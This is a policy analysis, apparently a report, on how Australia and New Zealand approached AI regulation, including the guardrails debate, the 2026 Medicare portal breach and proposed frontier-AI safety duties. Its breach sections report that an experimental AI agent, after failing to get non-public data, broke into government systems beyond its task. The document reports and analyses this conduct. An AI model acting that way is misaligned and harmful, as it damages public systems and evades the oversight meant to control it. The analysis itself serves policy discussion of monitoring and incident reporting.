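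The Commission's main evidence came from Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law with large fines. Studies found that it cut European firms' data storage by 26% relative to that of American firms, reduced investment in technology start-ups by 24%, and halved the number of new apps. This is good evidence that a broad technology law can have large costs. But the European law applies to nearly every organisation that handles personal data, whereas the guardrails would have exempted most uses of AI. The Commission also acknowledged that most of the evidence was short-term and that the effects might have faded as firms adapted.

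Some companies seemed to want a decision more than they wanted to avoid rules. The accounting software company MYOB asked for a timetable, a clearer definition of high-risk uses and an explanation of who would be legally responsible. Montu, a health company, feared excessive regulation but said a lack of clear rules "creates risks of its own". The government took 15 months to decide about the guardrails, and the delay may have caused some of the uncertainty companies complained about.

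The proposed guardrails did not obviously deter investment in data centres. In 2024, the year Husic proposed them, Australia attracted US$6.7 billion in data centre investment, the second-highest amount in the world, according to the Australian Government. This is only weak evidence against the industry argument, because the proposal came late in the year and the guardrails mainly concerned AI systems rather than data centres.

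The Commission concluded, partly from submissions by Microsoft, Telstra and the Commonwealth Bank, that large organisations already used practices similar to the guardrails. Compliance would therefore probably have been fairly cheap for large companies, and probably would not have changed their behaviour much. Most of the extra cost, and perhaps most of the benefit, would have come from smaller businesses without formal procedures.

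Supporters of the guardrails argued that rules would increase investment by making people trust AI. Husic's department took this view when it proposed the guardrails, and he was still publicly calling for an AI Act in November 2025, after he had left the ministry. The survey evidence that rules would increase people's use of AI is weak, so neither side had a reliable estimate of the economic effect.

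### Whether a small market should follow others

Industry's final argument is that a small country should not write unusual rules. Australia imports much of its AI, and its software companies want to sell overseas, so the Commission thought Australia should be a "regulation taker" that keeps its rules consistent with international ones.

The difficulty is that other countries disagree. The Commission reviewed the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and treated several American states separately. Places with broad AI laws, mainly in the European Union, accounted for 35% of the group's economic output. Places with narrow AI laws, such as Japan and California, accounted for 16%, and places that had passed no AI laws accounted for 49%.

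Advocates can therefore choose whichever example suits them. Scott Farquhar, chair of the Tech Council, said in 2025 that Australia's copyright law was out of step with the United States and Europe, which allow some use of copyright material for AI training. It is not obvious why Australia should follow Europe on copyright but ignore Europe's AI Act.

The industry department based the guardrails on European and proposed Canadian law and on international standards, so that global companies would not need a separate system for Australia. But Canada's bill lapsed before the country's 2025 election, which shows the risk of copying a law that another country has not yet passed. It would be safer to let companies meet an Australian duty by showing that they had met an equivalent foreign one. This would save global companies money but do little for small Australian businesses that sell only at home.

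In comments collected by Scimex, Timothy Koskie of the University of Sydney said that Australia had a strong history of leading on technology legislation and winning international support for it. He doubted that existing laws would cope with AI, because they had failed to protect news media when online platforms took much of their revenue.

### The Senate committee and the National AI Plan

The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence had sided with the supporters of AI-specific law in November 2024. Its 13 recommendations included an AI Act along the lines of the department's third option, which would define high-risk AI by principles and a list of examples, including general-purpose models. The committee also wanted the definition to cover AI that affects people's rights at work, and developers to disclose and pay for the copyright material they used. Coalition members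 commented on all 13 recommendations but proposed no alternatives.

In the National AI Plan of December 2025, the Australian Government instead made existing law the foundation and told regulators to report any gaps to the new AISI. It also promised that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary. This approach was close to the Commission's procedure, but it lacked a timetable for the missing reviews and a test for deciding when existing law had failed.

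Experts disagreed about the change. Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor at Macquarie University, told Scimex that relying on gap analysis would help avoid overlapping laws. Javaan Chahl, an engineer at the University of South Australia, argued that it was almost impossible to define AI precisely enough for a court without including ordinary software. His concern is reasonable because the department's definition covered systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, which could include fairly simple statistical programs.

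Others thought the plan neglected safety. Rajesh Johnsam of Flinders University worried that global technology companies might take it to mean that profit could come before Australians' safety. Joseph Davis, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Sydney, thought its treatment of risk was its weakest part. Dana Rezazadegan of Swinburne University of Technology wanted independent testing before release and strict controls on high-risk uses, similar to what the guardrails would have required.

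The Australian Government responded to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, more than 16 months after the committee's final report. It grouped its answers by subject and did not say which recommendations it accepted or rejected. It effectively refused the request for an AI Act, repeating that established laws would remain the foundation for regulating AI.

The committee had more success on narrower subjects. The government had ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining, a technique used in AI training, and was discussing licensing with creators and technology companies. It was also planning a technology-neutral framework for automated decisions in government services and considering a right to request meaningful information about those decisions.

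The response left room for further action as frontier AI became more capable, and in July 2026 the government returned to mandatory rules.

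## Rules and a regulator for frontier AI companies

The rules Australia announced in November 2026 would give companies that develop frontier AI safety duties whatever their customers use it for. The guardrails the government had dropped also covered high-risk uses. If a bank built its loan software on an OpenAI model, the guardrails would have required the bank to test the software, tell applicants about it and let them challenge the result. Under the new plan, only OpenAI would have duties, and they would begin while the model was still an internal experiment.

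Some safety advocates had wanted this narrower focus from the start. A 2024 submission summarised in *Mandatory Guardrails*, apparently by Good Ancestors, supported duties on frontier developers and warned that a single set of guardrails for everyone who develops or uses AI would regulate some too much and others too little. But the narrower focus would not help a rejected loan applicant or the victims of another Robodebt.

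### The speech of July 2026

Albanese (2026) announced the Australian Standards for AI on 15 July in *AI in Australia's interests*. He wanted to turn the government's March expectations of large data centres into a single mandatory framework. The next generation of large data centres would have to pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, supply at least as much energy as they used, and minimise their water use. AI companies could not train models on Australian books, music, art or news unless the artist controlled how the work was used, including the price. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reports that the new Office of AI would draft the standards and that legislation was expected in early 2027.

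Albanese mentioned frontier AI once in the speech, as a kind of investment that Australia hoped to attract. He did not mention the AISI or discuss testing models, losing control of them or reporting incidents. He said it was "not our goal to try and legislate for every possible eventuality or risk". In the media release *AI in Australia's interests*, his office mentioned the institute only in passing, while promising a list of consumer safety priorities.

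His reasons for acting early apply to frontier safety too. He argued that governments had been about a decade late in limiting social media, and that AI companies' need for land and energy lets Australia set its terms now. But that need gives Australia leverage only over companies that want to build there.

The law firm Corrs concluded in *Five decisions that will define Australia's AI future* that the standards were broader than the old guardrails and not a new version of them. It was unclear whether the legislation would contain detailed rules, as in the European Union, or general principles. When Albanese spoke, an OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government website, but nobody in the government knew about it.

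### The Medicare portal breach

The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI used for internal training and evaluation, without all its usual safeguards. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that its task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. According to Information Age, it first tried to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and failed. Early on 19 June, Canberra time, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. (Albanese gave the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States.)

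The agent retrieved public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had also read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that the agent accessed three other systems, so the name "the Medicare breach" may be too narrow.

OpenAI's security team found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, other personal information or login details, or that it had deleted data or kept a way to regain access. Richard Marles, the Deputy Prime Minister, said the data was aggregated and had since become public. Albanese called the direct effects minor. These assurances are plausible, but much of the published evidence comes from OpenAI's own review, and the government was still investigating in November.

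Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the minister Katy Gallagher tabled in parliament on 23 November, show where the time went:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
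| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and report it to the Australian Signals Directorate | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AISI learn of the incident | 92 |

OpenAI caused most of the delay. It discovered the breach only when it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs, then took about another month to tell anyone in Australia. It sent its warning at 2.42 am to an inbox for tips from the public. The Guardian found that OpenAI had used AI to help write the email.

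The government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. Services Australia's security staff checked the inbox once a day, so they found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and began to verify it after the weekend. In later messages, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready to.

OpenAI apologised on 29 September and conceded that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also apologised to the parliamentary committee on AI.

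### The rapid review

By the end of September, the government had ordered departments to check the security of outdated computer systems as a first response, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a wider review. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, released on 24 September, required officials to determine whether existing laws, governance and information-sharing were adequate for a cyber incident involving AI. Officials finished this review, in effect a gap analysis for one kind of harm, in less than seven weeks. The Productivity Commission had set no deadline for the broader reviews it wanted.

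On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations and accepted them all. Under some of the most important, including the one on compulsory incident reporting, officials need only consider or explore an idea, so accepting them does not commit the government to adopting it.

Another proposal is to explore ways of encouraging developers to report incidents and near misses promptly, such as legal protection for those who do. Australia already restricts how agencies can use information that a company volunteers about a cyberattack. Similar protection would make AI companies more candid, but it could make it harder for a regulator to penalise them. One solution would be to protect prompt reports of near misses but not late reports of breaches.

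Other recommendations concern the government's own defences. Agencies should train staff in AI, improve basic security and expose fewer systems to the internet. These measures would also help against human hackers, so they are worthwhile even if such AI incidents prove rare. Agencies responsible for national crisis plans also have until the end of 2026 to report on how AI could affect the hazards those plans cover. A year earlier, Good Ancestors had asked for a separate AI crisis plan, so the reporting requirement partly meets its request.

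Albanese suggested that the government had withheld the review's findings for national security reasons. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Marles said the findings made clear that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place". Outsiders cannot check this, and the urgent stocktake of outdated systems suggests that the protections are weaker than he described.

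### The joint select committee

While officials worked on the review, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence was holding its own inquiry. The committee sent Albanese a letter of early advice on 12 October. The next day, The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the letter, and one senator's concern about interference. If ministers did help shape the letter, it is weak evidence that parliament pushed them into creating a regulator.

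Critics also questioned how hard the committee was pressing the companies. On 14 October the Australia Institute, a think tank, published an article by Darcie Newland in The Point. *AI Select Committee* asked whether the inquiry was scrutiny or a corporate sales pitch.

The final report appeared in late November, two weeks after Albanese had announced the regulator. Dynamic Business lists a new safety regulator and copyright payments among the report's subjects. The committee was therefore supporting the government's existing decision to create a regulator. In Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* (2026), several technology executives called the recommendations a solid start, provided the government acted on them.

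Any formal dissent from the report seems to have attracted little attention. The independent senator David Pocock has accused the major parties of putting AI ahead of the community, according to *Pocock* (2026), an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper.

### The duties announced in November

Albanese announced the frontier AI rules on the day he released the recommendations, but they are a separate set of proposals. They would apply to all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, as Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists six duties:

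- Security controls: protect models throughout development and deployment. This could include limits on which outside systems an experimental agent can reach.
- Risk management: identify and manage the serious risks of each model, such as its ability to help with a cyberattack.
- Incident reporting: notify the government rapidly when something goes wrong.
- Independent evaluation: let outsiders test models instead of relying only on the company's own results.
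- Published frameworks: maintain and publish a document that explains how the company handles safety and security.
- Updated standards: adapt as the government changes its requirements to keep pace with the technology.

The new regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that break the rules. Officials said the AISI would carry out the independent assessments, which would separate model testing from enforcement. This is sensible because developers can discuss technical problems more freely with testers who cannot fine them, although the regulator will still need to see the results.

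Much remains undecided. In early December 2026 the position was as follows:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| A regulator for frontier AI companies | Announced, but needs legislation |
| The six duties | Announced, with details to follow more consultation |
| Penalties | Announced, but without amounts |
| A fixed deadline for reporting incidents | To be considered |
| Legal protection for companies that report | To be explored |
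| New criminal offences | To be considered |
| Legislation | Expected in early 2027, with no set date |

The government has decided that companies must report incidents, but not how soon or exactly which ones. It has not said how advanced a company's models must be for the rules to apply, or published an estimate of what compliance would cost.

### The "failure to prevent" offence

The eighth recommendation asks the Attorney-General's Department to consider changes to criminal law. One option is criminal penalties for egregious breaches of the new rules. Another is a separate "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if:

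1. it was responsible for developing an AI model
2. the model engaged in harmful conduct
3. the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

The offence would fill a gap in the law. Prosecutors usually have to prove that someone intended a crime or was reckless about it. When an AI agent breaks into a website without being told to, it may be that nobody intended the crime or was reckless, even if the company was careless. The Home Affairs Minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Australia already has a comparable offence for companies that fail to prevent foreign bribery.

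"Reasonable steps" is the hardest term to define. If a developer tests an agent on a copy of the internet, monitors it and stops it at the first sign of trouble, a court would probably accept that the developer had been careful. If it gives an agent live internet access and checks the records two months later, its defence is much weaker. For cases in between, courts would need technical standards, which the six duties could supply. Meeting those standards would give a company a good defence, which it would lack if it had ignored them.

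"Harmful conduct" also needs a definition. An agent that breaks into a computer and copies statistics the government was about to publish may do almost no damage. Parliament would have to decide whether the break-in alone counts as harmful.

### Whether the rules would have stopped the breach

Security controls would have had the best chance of preventing the Medicare breach. The agent's failed attempt on the Institute of Health and Welfare was a warning sign. If OpenAI had been monitoring the agent in real time and had set it to stop after such an attempt, the agent might never have reached the Medicare portal. But a duty to "maintain security controls" would achieve this only if the standards specified how companies must supervise internal agents. Otherwise, OpenAI could argue that its existing controls were enough.

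Risk management might have led to the same precautions, because OpenAI would have had to consider what an agent with fewer safeguards could do on the open internet. Independent evaluation would have helped only if it covered unreleased models like this one.

The effect of incident reporting is easier to estimate. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, so if the law had required companies to report incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, the government would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. A reporting deadline could even discourage companies from looking for incidents, unless the law also requires them to monitor their agents.

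A report also has to reach someone who will act on it. If OpenAI had emailed the same inbox on 15 August, the message might still have taken nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. A regulator with staff on call could reduce this to a few hours. This change depends on how the government organises itself and could begin before parliament passes any law.

A published safety framework would probably have made little immediate difference, but it could have let outsiders compare what OpenAI promised about internal agents with what it did. Penalties might have made the company more careful beforehand and quicker to disclose the breach, but only if they were large.

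Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether the incident would have broken the proposed laws. On the published facts, OpenAI would probably have breached a duty to notify the government rapidly. Whether it would have breached the other proposed duties, or committed the new offence, depends on details the government has not yet written.

### Whether reporting comes too late

Critics can fairly object that a report arrives after the harm. A quick report of a data breach still lets an agency fix the weakness before someone else uses it, but if a model helped a terrorist make a pathogen, a report after the attack would save very few people.

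Reporting is only one of six duties, so this objection is not decisive. Reports of near misses can also prevent later harm. If one company reports that its agents tend to attack websites that refuse them access, others can check whether their own agents do the same. Aviation regulators use reports of planes that nearly collided in the same way. Near-miss reporting works only if companies disclose embarrassing events that caused no damage, so the proposed legal protection could matter as much as the penalties.

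### Penalties and foreign companies

Toby Walsh wanted the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable. He doubted that fines would change much, saying, "It's almost impossible to fine them enough." A US$50 million penalty would be enormous for most Australian businesses, but it would equal about one day of OpenAI's spending on research and development in 2025.

Parliament could deal with this by setting penalties as a share of a company's worldwide revenue. Personal liability would worry executives more, but a "failure to prevent" offence applies to the company, so it would not by itself achieve what Walsh wants. Several other Australian experts called for OpenAI to be prosecuted over the June breach, but the Guardian reported that the company would not face criminal penalties.

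Collecting a penalty from a foreign company is another problem. *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026), an Associated Press story in The New Indian Express, reports that the standards would apply to all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. A regulator could put pressure on a company with offices, customers and data centres in Australia, because the company has business there to lose. It would struggle to put pressure on a company that only publishes an open-weight model for anyone to download. Inspecting a foreign laboratory would usually require the company's consent or another government's help.

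Strict rules might keep some companies away, which would leave the regulator with less power over them. The government argues that the rules will attract investment by building trust. It has little direct evidence for this, though a company that plans to spend billions on Australian data centres is unlikely to leave over a duty to report incidents.

### How much power the government would gain

The rules would give the government access to valuable and dangerous technology. Evaluators could see unreleased models, and a leak could help a competitor or a criminal. The committee's proposal goes further by giving security agencies early access to new models. The Australian Signals Directorate defends government networks but also conducts cyber operations overseas, so it could have its own uses for a model that finds security weaknesses. A duty to follow updated standards could also let officials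 impose requirements that parliament has never debated.

The best reply is that developers already hold this power with very little public scrutiny, and the breach showed that they can miss serious problems for weeks. But the government has a mixed record on openness, since it withheld the review's findings. Parliament could limit the danger by restricting what agencies may do with the models they test, requiring the regulator to publish its decisions, and letting its members block new standards. Companies would also need a right of appeal, because otherwise a minister could use a safety rule to punish a developer for unrelated reasons.

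A regulator can also fail by being too weak. ACS, the computing association, asked for clear requirements for the people who test models and investigate incidents. Its chief executive, Prins Ralston, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" The rapid review addressed this only partly, by asking the AISI to consider what capacity it needs.

### What companies, unions and advocates stand to gain or lose

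OpenAI has apologised for its handling of the breach, but the apology does not show whether the company would support criminal liability. Kwon's appearance before the committee did at least put a senior executive on the public record.

Anthropic has already signed a memorandum of understanding with the government, and independent evaluation would turn its voluntary cooperation into a legal duty. A developer that already cooperates has some reason to welcome this, because its competitors would have to accept the same tests. It might still object to publishing details that help attackers, or to repeating tests it has already done with the British institute. The government could avoid repeating tests by accepting foreign results where the tests are equivalent.

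The Tech Council argued in 2025 that mandatory rules should wait until gap analyses were complete. The rapid review weakens that argument for AI-driven cyber incidents, but not for dangers it did not cover, such as biological weapons. The new duties would probably not apply to most of the council's members, because they use or adapt frontier models instead of developing them. Members could still be affected if developers responded by raising prices or delaying releases in Australia.

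Unions had hoped that the AISI would hold overseas developers to Australian law. The regulator could actually do so, but its duties would do little for a warehouse worker rostered by an unfair algorithm. Unions therefore still have to pursue workplace rules separately.

Catastrophic-risk advocates would gain the most from the November plan. It includes the published safety frameworks and incident reporting that Good Ancestors had asked for, but not an explicit duty to publish the results of risk assessments or the higher standard that the group wanted for open-weight models. Advocates can ask for both during the consultation before the 2027 bill.

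## New Zealand's light-touch approach

New Zealand's ministers describe their AI policy as light-touch. They rely on existing law and voluntary guidance, and add AI rules only where someone shows a need. Australia's National AI Plan also began from existing law, but by December 2026 New Zealand had made no move towards mandatory rules comparable to Australia's.

### What ministers mean by it

Judith Collins, then the technology minister, took the policy to Cabinet in June 2024 in a paper published by the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) as *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Collins proposed that government consider regulating AI only to "unlock innovation or address acute risks". It would adapt existing law, or use industry codes, technical standards and audits, in preference to passing an AI Act. She warned that rules based on "speculated harms" could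 be too broad for a technology with so many uses.

Those two phrases conflict when the danger is a catastrophe that has not happened yet. A model that might help someone make a pathogen is both an acute risk and a speculated harm, so the policy does not settle whether government should act on it.

Collins also adopted the OECD's AI principles, which cover matters such as transparency, safety and human rights. Nobody enforces them, though governments that sign up face some pressure to follow them.

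Her successor, Shane Reti, published the country's first national strategy in July 2025, making New Zealand the last OECD member to have one. MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) aims to make the country a "sophisticated adopter" of other countries' models, because building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Voluntary guidance for businesses accompanied the strategy.

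In MBIE's *Going for Growth* (2025), the Cabinet paper behind the strategy, Reti promised that New Zealand's rules would be "no more restrictive than comparator countries in the OECD". The promise sets an upper limit on regulation but no minimum. Australia is an obvious comparator, so if its frontier AI law passes in 2027, New Zealand could probably match it without breaking the promise.

### Where the $76 billion comes from

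In his foreword to the strategy, Reti cited Microsoft for an estimate that generative AI could be worth NZ$76 billion by 2038, or more than 15% of GDP. His Cabinet paper credited both Microsoft and the consulting firm Accenture, and gave the figure as "up to $75 billion", along with 275 hours saved per worker each year. Both companies benefit if businesses believe the estimate, because Microsoft sells AI and Accenture sells advice on using it.

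The estimate of a 15% rise in GDP looks optimistic. The 275 hours saved are 15% of the 1,840 hours a full-time employee works in a year (40 hours a week for 46 weeks). The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that nearly all the time saved would have to become extra output. A receptionist who spends less time on email adds nothing to GDP if there is no other work to do. Australia's Productivity Commission expected AI to raise annual output by 4.3% over a decade, less than a third of the 15% estimate.

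Like the Commission's figure, the estimate does not show what stricter rules would cost.

### The law that already applies

Suppose a supermarket uses facial recognition to spot known shoplifters, and the system wrongly identifies a customer. The Privacy Act controls how the shop collects and uses images of faces. The Privacy Commissioner's binding biometrics code, which took effect in November 2025, also requires the shop to judge beforehand whether the system is effective and proportionate, put safeguards in place and tell customers about it. The Human Rights Act may apply if the system makes more mistakes with Māori customers, and the Fair Trading Act applies if the company that sold the system exaggerated its accuracy.

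The code is the most interesting of these because it regulates a particular technology before anyone is hurt. The Privacy Act lets the Commissioner issue it, so New Zealand can make binding rules for some kinds of AI without an AI Act.

Other regulators have explained how their existing powers apply. Xinhua's *New Zealand regulator issues AI guidance for businesses* (2026) reports that the Commerce Commission told companies in November that they remain responsible for decisions made by algorithms. A month earlier, the Reserve Bank and the Financial Markets Authority had set out how they expect financial institutions to handle cyber risks from frontier AI, including through strong basic security and control of supplier risks (Xinhua, *New Zealand regulators unveil supervisory expectations on AI-related cyber risks*, 2026). These expectations apply existing law to frontier AI fairly directly,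 but they leave banks to defend themselves and do not apply to the companies that develop the models.

Government agencies work mostly under voluntary commitments. Many have signed the Algorithm Charter, a promise to use algorithms fairly, ethically and transparently. The Government Chief Digital Officer issued updated guidance on generative AI in February 2025 and appointed an expert panel that June, according to Buddle Findlay's *Government Releases New Zealand's First AI Strategy*.

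An agency can drop a voluntary policy at any time. Pennington (2026) reported in *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended* that MBIE stopped work on its internal AI policy in March 2026. That month it also received advice to expand AI "across all common processes" and tried using AI to draft ministers' replies to letters. Staff had raised concerns about governance, risk assessments and Māori data, but the ministry did not tell them it had abandoned the policy. MBIE wrote the national strategy and has signed the Algorithm Charter, so its conduct weakens the case for self-regulation.

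The Privacy Commissioner has been the most useful critic inside government because he agrees that New Zealand does not yet need an AI-specific law, as he told Cabinet in 2024 and again in 2025. But in 2025 he added that he had yet to see any analysis of where existing rules worked and where they had gaps, and that some gaps were already known. He suggested updating the Privacy Act first. Ministers were relying on existing law without the gap analysis that even Australia's Productivity Commission considered necessary.

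### Māori data sovereignty and the Treaty of Waitangi

Māori data sovereignty is the principle that Māori should have authority over data about their people, language and lands. Its supporters appeal to the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840. The Māori text, Te Tiriti, guarantees chiefs' authority over their *taonga* (treasures), and supporters argue that data can be a taonga. Australia has no equivalent national treaty, so advocates there cannot make this argument.

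Suppose an *iwi* (tribe) puts recordings of its elders online, and an overseas company uses them to train a translation model that it sells to the iwi's schools. The Privacy Act protects identifiable individuals and generally does not cover people who have died, so it gives the iwi, as a group, little say over the recordings. A rule based on Māori data sovereignty would require the company to get the iwi's agreement, and perhaps to share the benefits.

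Collins acknowledged in her 2024 paper that the Crown "may have" Treaty obligations arising from AI. She had met the Data Iwi Leaders' Group, and reported a common view that the danger for Māori was being left out of AI's benefits. This is a minister's account of that view, and wanting access to AI does not rule out wanting control over data.

The 2025 strategy praises Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation whose software transcribes the Māori language with 92% accuracy. But in *New Zealand's AI strategy to drive economic growth*, Karl Wilson (2025) reported concern that the strategy did not mention the Treaty. In August 2026 a commission also called for AI policy centred on human rights and the Treaty, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Commission calls for human rights-centred, Te Tiriti focus to AI*.

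The Treaty gives advocates an option even when ministers are unsympathetic. Courts usually enforce it only where parliament has written it into an Act, but Māori can take claims to the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates the Crown's conduct and makes mostly non-binding recommendations. A claim could put pressure on the government over language data or automated welfare decisions, but it would be an indirect way to get a frontier model tested.

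### The open letter of September 2025

The strategy pleased business groups, but critics told RNZ it was "worryingly light" on ethics (*Government unveils its first-ever national artificial intelligence strategy*, 2025). Collin Bjork of Massey University told the Science Media Centre it was "a bit of a 'nothing burger'" because it promised few new policies and no practical steps on safety. Andrew Lensen's *New AI strategy is long on 'economic opportunity'* (2025) placed New Zealand among "the most relaxed nations" on AI regulation.

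Lensen, who teaches AI at Victoria University of Wellington, then organised the main public challenge to the policy. He wrote an open letter with Christopher McGavin, his partner in the firm LensenMcGavin AI, and Cassandra Mudgway of the University of Canterbury, according to The Spinoff's *Flight of the Conchords and AI*. More than 20 experts had signed the letter when it appeared on 1 September 2025. More than 500 people eventually signed, including the Green Party's co-leaders and people from AI start-ups.

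The letter called for regulation based on risk management, a national AI oversight body, and cooperation between the main parties to create both. IDM's *NZ Experts Demand Urgent AI Regulation* lists the harms that prompted it, including fake intimate images, discriminatory decisions and the manipulation of Māori narratives. Lensen said people told him about new harms almost daily. The letter's position is much closer to that of Digital Rights Watch than to that of the 2023 Australian letter, which asked the government to recognise catastrophic risk.

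Lensen's legal proposals are also fairly modest. He wants parliament to update the Official Information Act, the Bill of Rights Act, the Fair Trading Act and copyright law, according to The Spinoff's *Politicians are happy to use AI. Are they willing to regulate it?*. For instance, New Zealanders can ask an agency for information about a decision that affects them, but this is of little use if the agency relied on software whose results cannot be explained. The strategy allows for such updates "as and when needed", so the main disagreement is over whether they are needed now and who should be responsible for finding out.

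The government does not appear to have answered the letter in detail. Its clearest response to the general argument came during the 2026 election campaign, when National's technology spokesperson, Penny Simmonds, said the strategy was proportionate and warned against regulating "hypothetical scenarios". That is a fair objection to some forecasts of catastrophe, but it does not apply to the letter's main examples. Members of parliament already treat sexual deepfakes as a real problem, and in May 2026 a bill to combat such deepfakes, put forward by National's coalition partner ACT, passed its first reading.

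### The case for light-touch

Supporters mostly value certainty. In Scoop's *New AI Strategy A Confidence Boost For Kiwi Business*, Simon Bridges of the Auckland Business Chamber said the strategy "removes unintended barriers and clears up uncertainty". The claim about barriers is premature, since Reti told Cabinet that the strategy had no legislative implications. The government had promised to remove barriers but had not yet removed any. The claim about uncertainty is more plausible, because a company that expects no AI Act can plan accordingly.

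The AI Forum, the main industry body, has more than 230 member organisations. Reti reported that its response was positive on balance, with a range of views from industry, academics and a Māori advisory panel. Many others he consulted wanted the government to do more, including investing in infrastructure.

Fear of regulation does not seem to be holding businesses back. The strategy cites surveys in which 68% of small and medium businesses in New Zealand had no plans to evaluate or invest in AI, while 38% of those in Australia were not planning to adopt it. The questions differed, so the gap is only approximate. But Australian businesses were apparently keener on AI even though Australia had spent much of this period considering mandatory guardrails.

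### Why so few people work on catastrophic risk

New Zealand has no obvious counterpart to Good Ancestors, whose paid staff lobby government on catastrophic risk. AI Safety Australia and New Zealand serves both countries, and the training programme TARA has offered Auckland as a possible location. Otherwise the community consists mainly of volunteers and small local groups in Auckland and Christchurch, plus academics who comment on safety alongside their other work.

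There appears to be no reliable count of people working on AI safety in New Zealand. The 2026 Christchurch conference sought travel grants for only 16 people, and some of them probably worked on AI harms in general. Fewer than ten people may well be paid to work full-time on catastrophic risk.

New Zealand's population, about a fifth of Australia's, explains much of this. In proportion, an Australian charity with five staff would have a New Zealand counterpart with one. But population does not explain why 500 people signed a letter about present harms while no similar campaign formed around catastrophic risk.

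Lack of money is probably part of the reason. Foreign philanthropy helped pay for organisers in Australia, whereas those running the Christchurch conference had to appeal for money to cover participants' travel. There is some local support for public debate, such as the award Lensen won in March 2026 for acting as a critic of society. The Gama Foundation, a philanthropic trust, sponsored the award, according to Scoop's *Debating The Future Of AI And Entrepreneurship Wins Academics Critic And Conscience* (2026), but it does not fund a policy office.

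Emigration is harder to assess because nobody seems to have tracked how many safety specialists leave. New Zealanders can live and work in Australia without applying for a visa in advance, so a researcher in Wellington can easily take a job at a university in Sydney. However, the AISI's citizenship rule bars them from the most obvious employer. New Zealand has so few safety specialists that losing two or three could end a local group.

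Advocates have also lacked an institute to campaign for. New Zealand did not sign the Seoul passage on safety institutes, and Alistair Knott observed in *NZ's AI Strategy* that the government did not seem to be working on one. But Australia had no institute either when campaigners there began asking for one, so New Zealand's lack of an institute is partly a result of weak advocacy as well as a cause of it.

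### The 2026 election

The attacks by AI agents on outside computer systems briefly brought frontier risks into New Zealand politics. *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026) collected experts' reactions on 15 September. According to *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow* (Mitchell, 2026), the experts doubted that countries could agree to restrain AI, and called for a national AI office or institute and a stronger voice in international talks. In *Prioritise the greatest risks*, Alexander Gillespie (2026) also offered principles for a stronger national position. On 17 September, the commentator Simon Wilson (*Why aren't our politicians worried about AI?*, 2026) asked why leaders were so calm about warnings of extinction.

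The parties concentrated on other things. News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026), from a site that uses AI to produce its news, found that every party with a published AI policy wanted new data centres to supply their own power. They disagreed about whether AI needed a dedicated office:

| Party | Central body for AI | Other proposals |
|---|---|---|
| National | None; departments share the work | Keep the 2025 strategy |
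| ACT | None, but someone in government to monitor developments overseas | A law against sexual deepfakes |
| Labour | An Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department | An online safety regulator, payment for creators, human accountability for government decisions |
| Greens | An AI office that would become an independent commission | Public registers, audits of high-risk algorithms, a right to opt out of AI-assisted decisions |

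Labour's plan, *AI in New Zealand's Interests* (2026), closely resembles the one Albanese had announced two months earlier, even in its title. Both included a central office, conditions on data centres and control for creators. Neither Labour's launch statement, *Election 2026* (2026), nor Albanese's July speech mentioned testing frontier models.

New Zealanders voted on 7 November. The three governing parties, National, ACT and New Zealand First, won 65 of the 130 seats, according to Inquisitr's *New Zealand PM Luxon's coalition falls a seat short of majority* (2026). They need the centrist Opportunity Party, which won seven seats, to stay in power (Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026)). The other parties, including Opportunity, also won 65 in total, so Labour could not form a majority without one of the governing parties.

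Talks were still under way on 6 December, when Prime Minister Christopher Luxon was assigning departing ministers' portfolios to acting ministers (1News' *Luxon steps in as acting finance minister as five ministers depart* (2026)). If he stays in office, the light-touch approach will probably continue. None of the Opportunity Party's five conditions for joining a government concerns AI.

Albanese announced Australia's frontier AI regulator three days after New Zealand's election. No New Zealand minister appears to have responded prominently, which is understandable because the government did not know whether it would stay in office.

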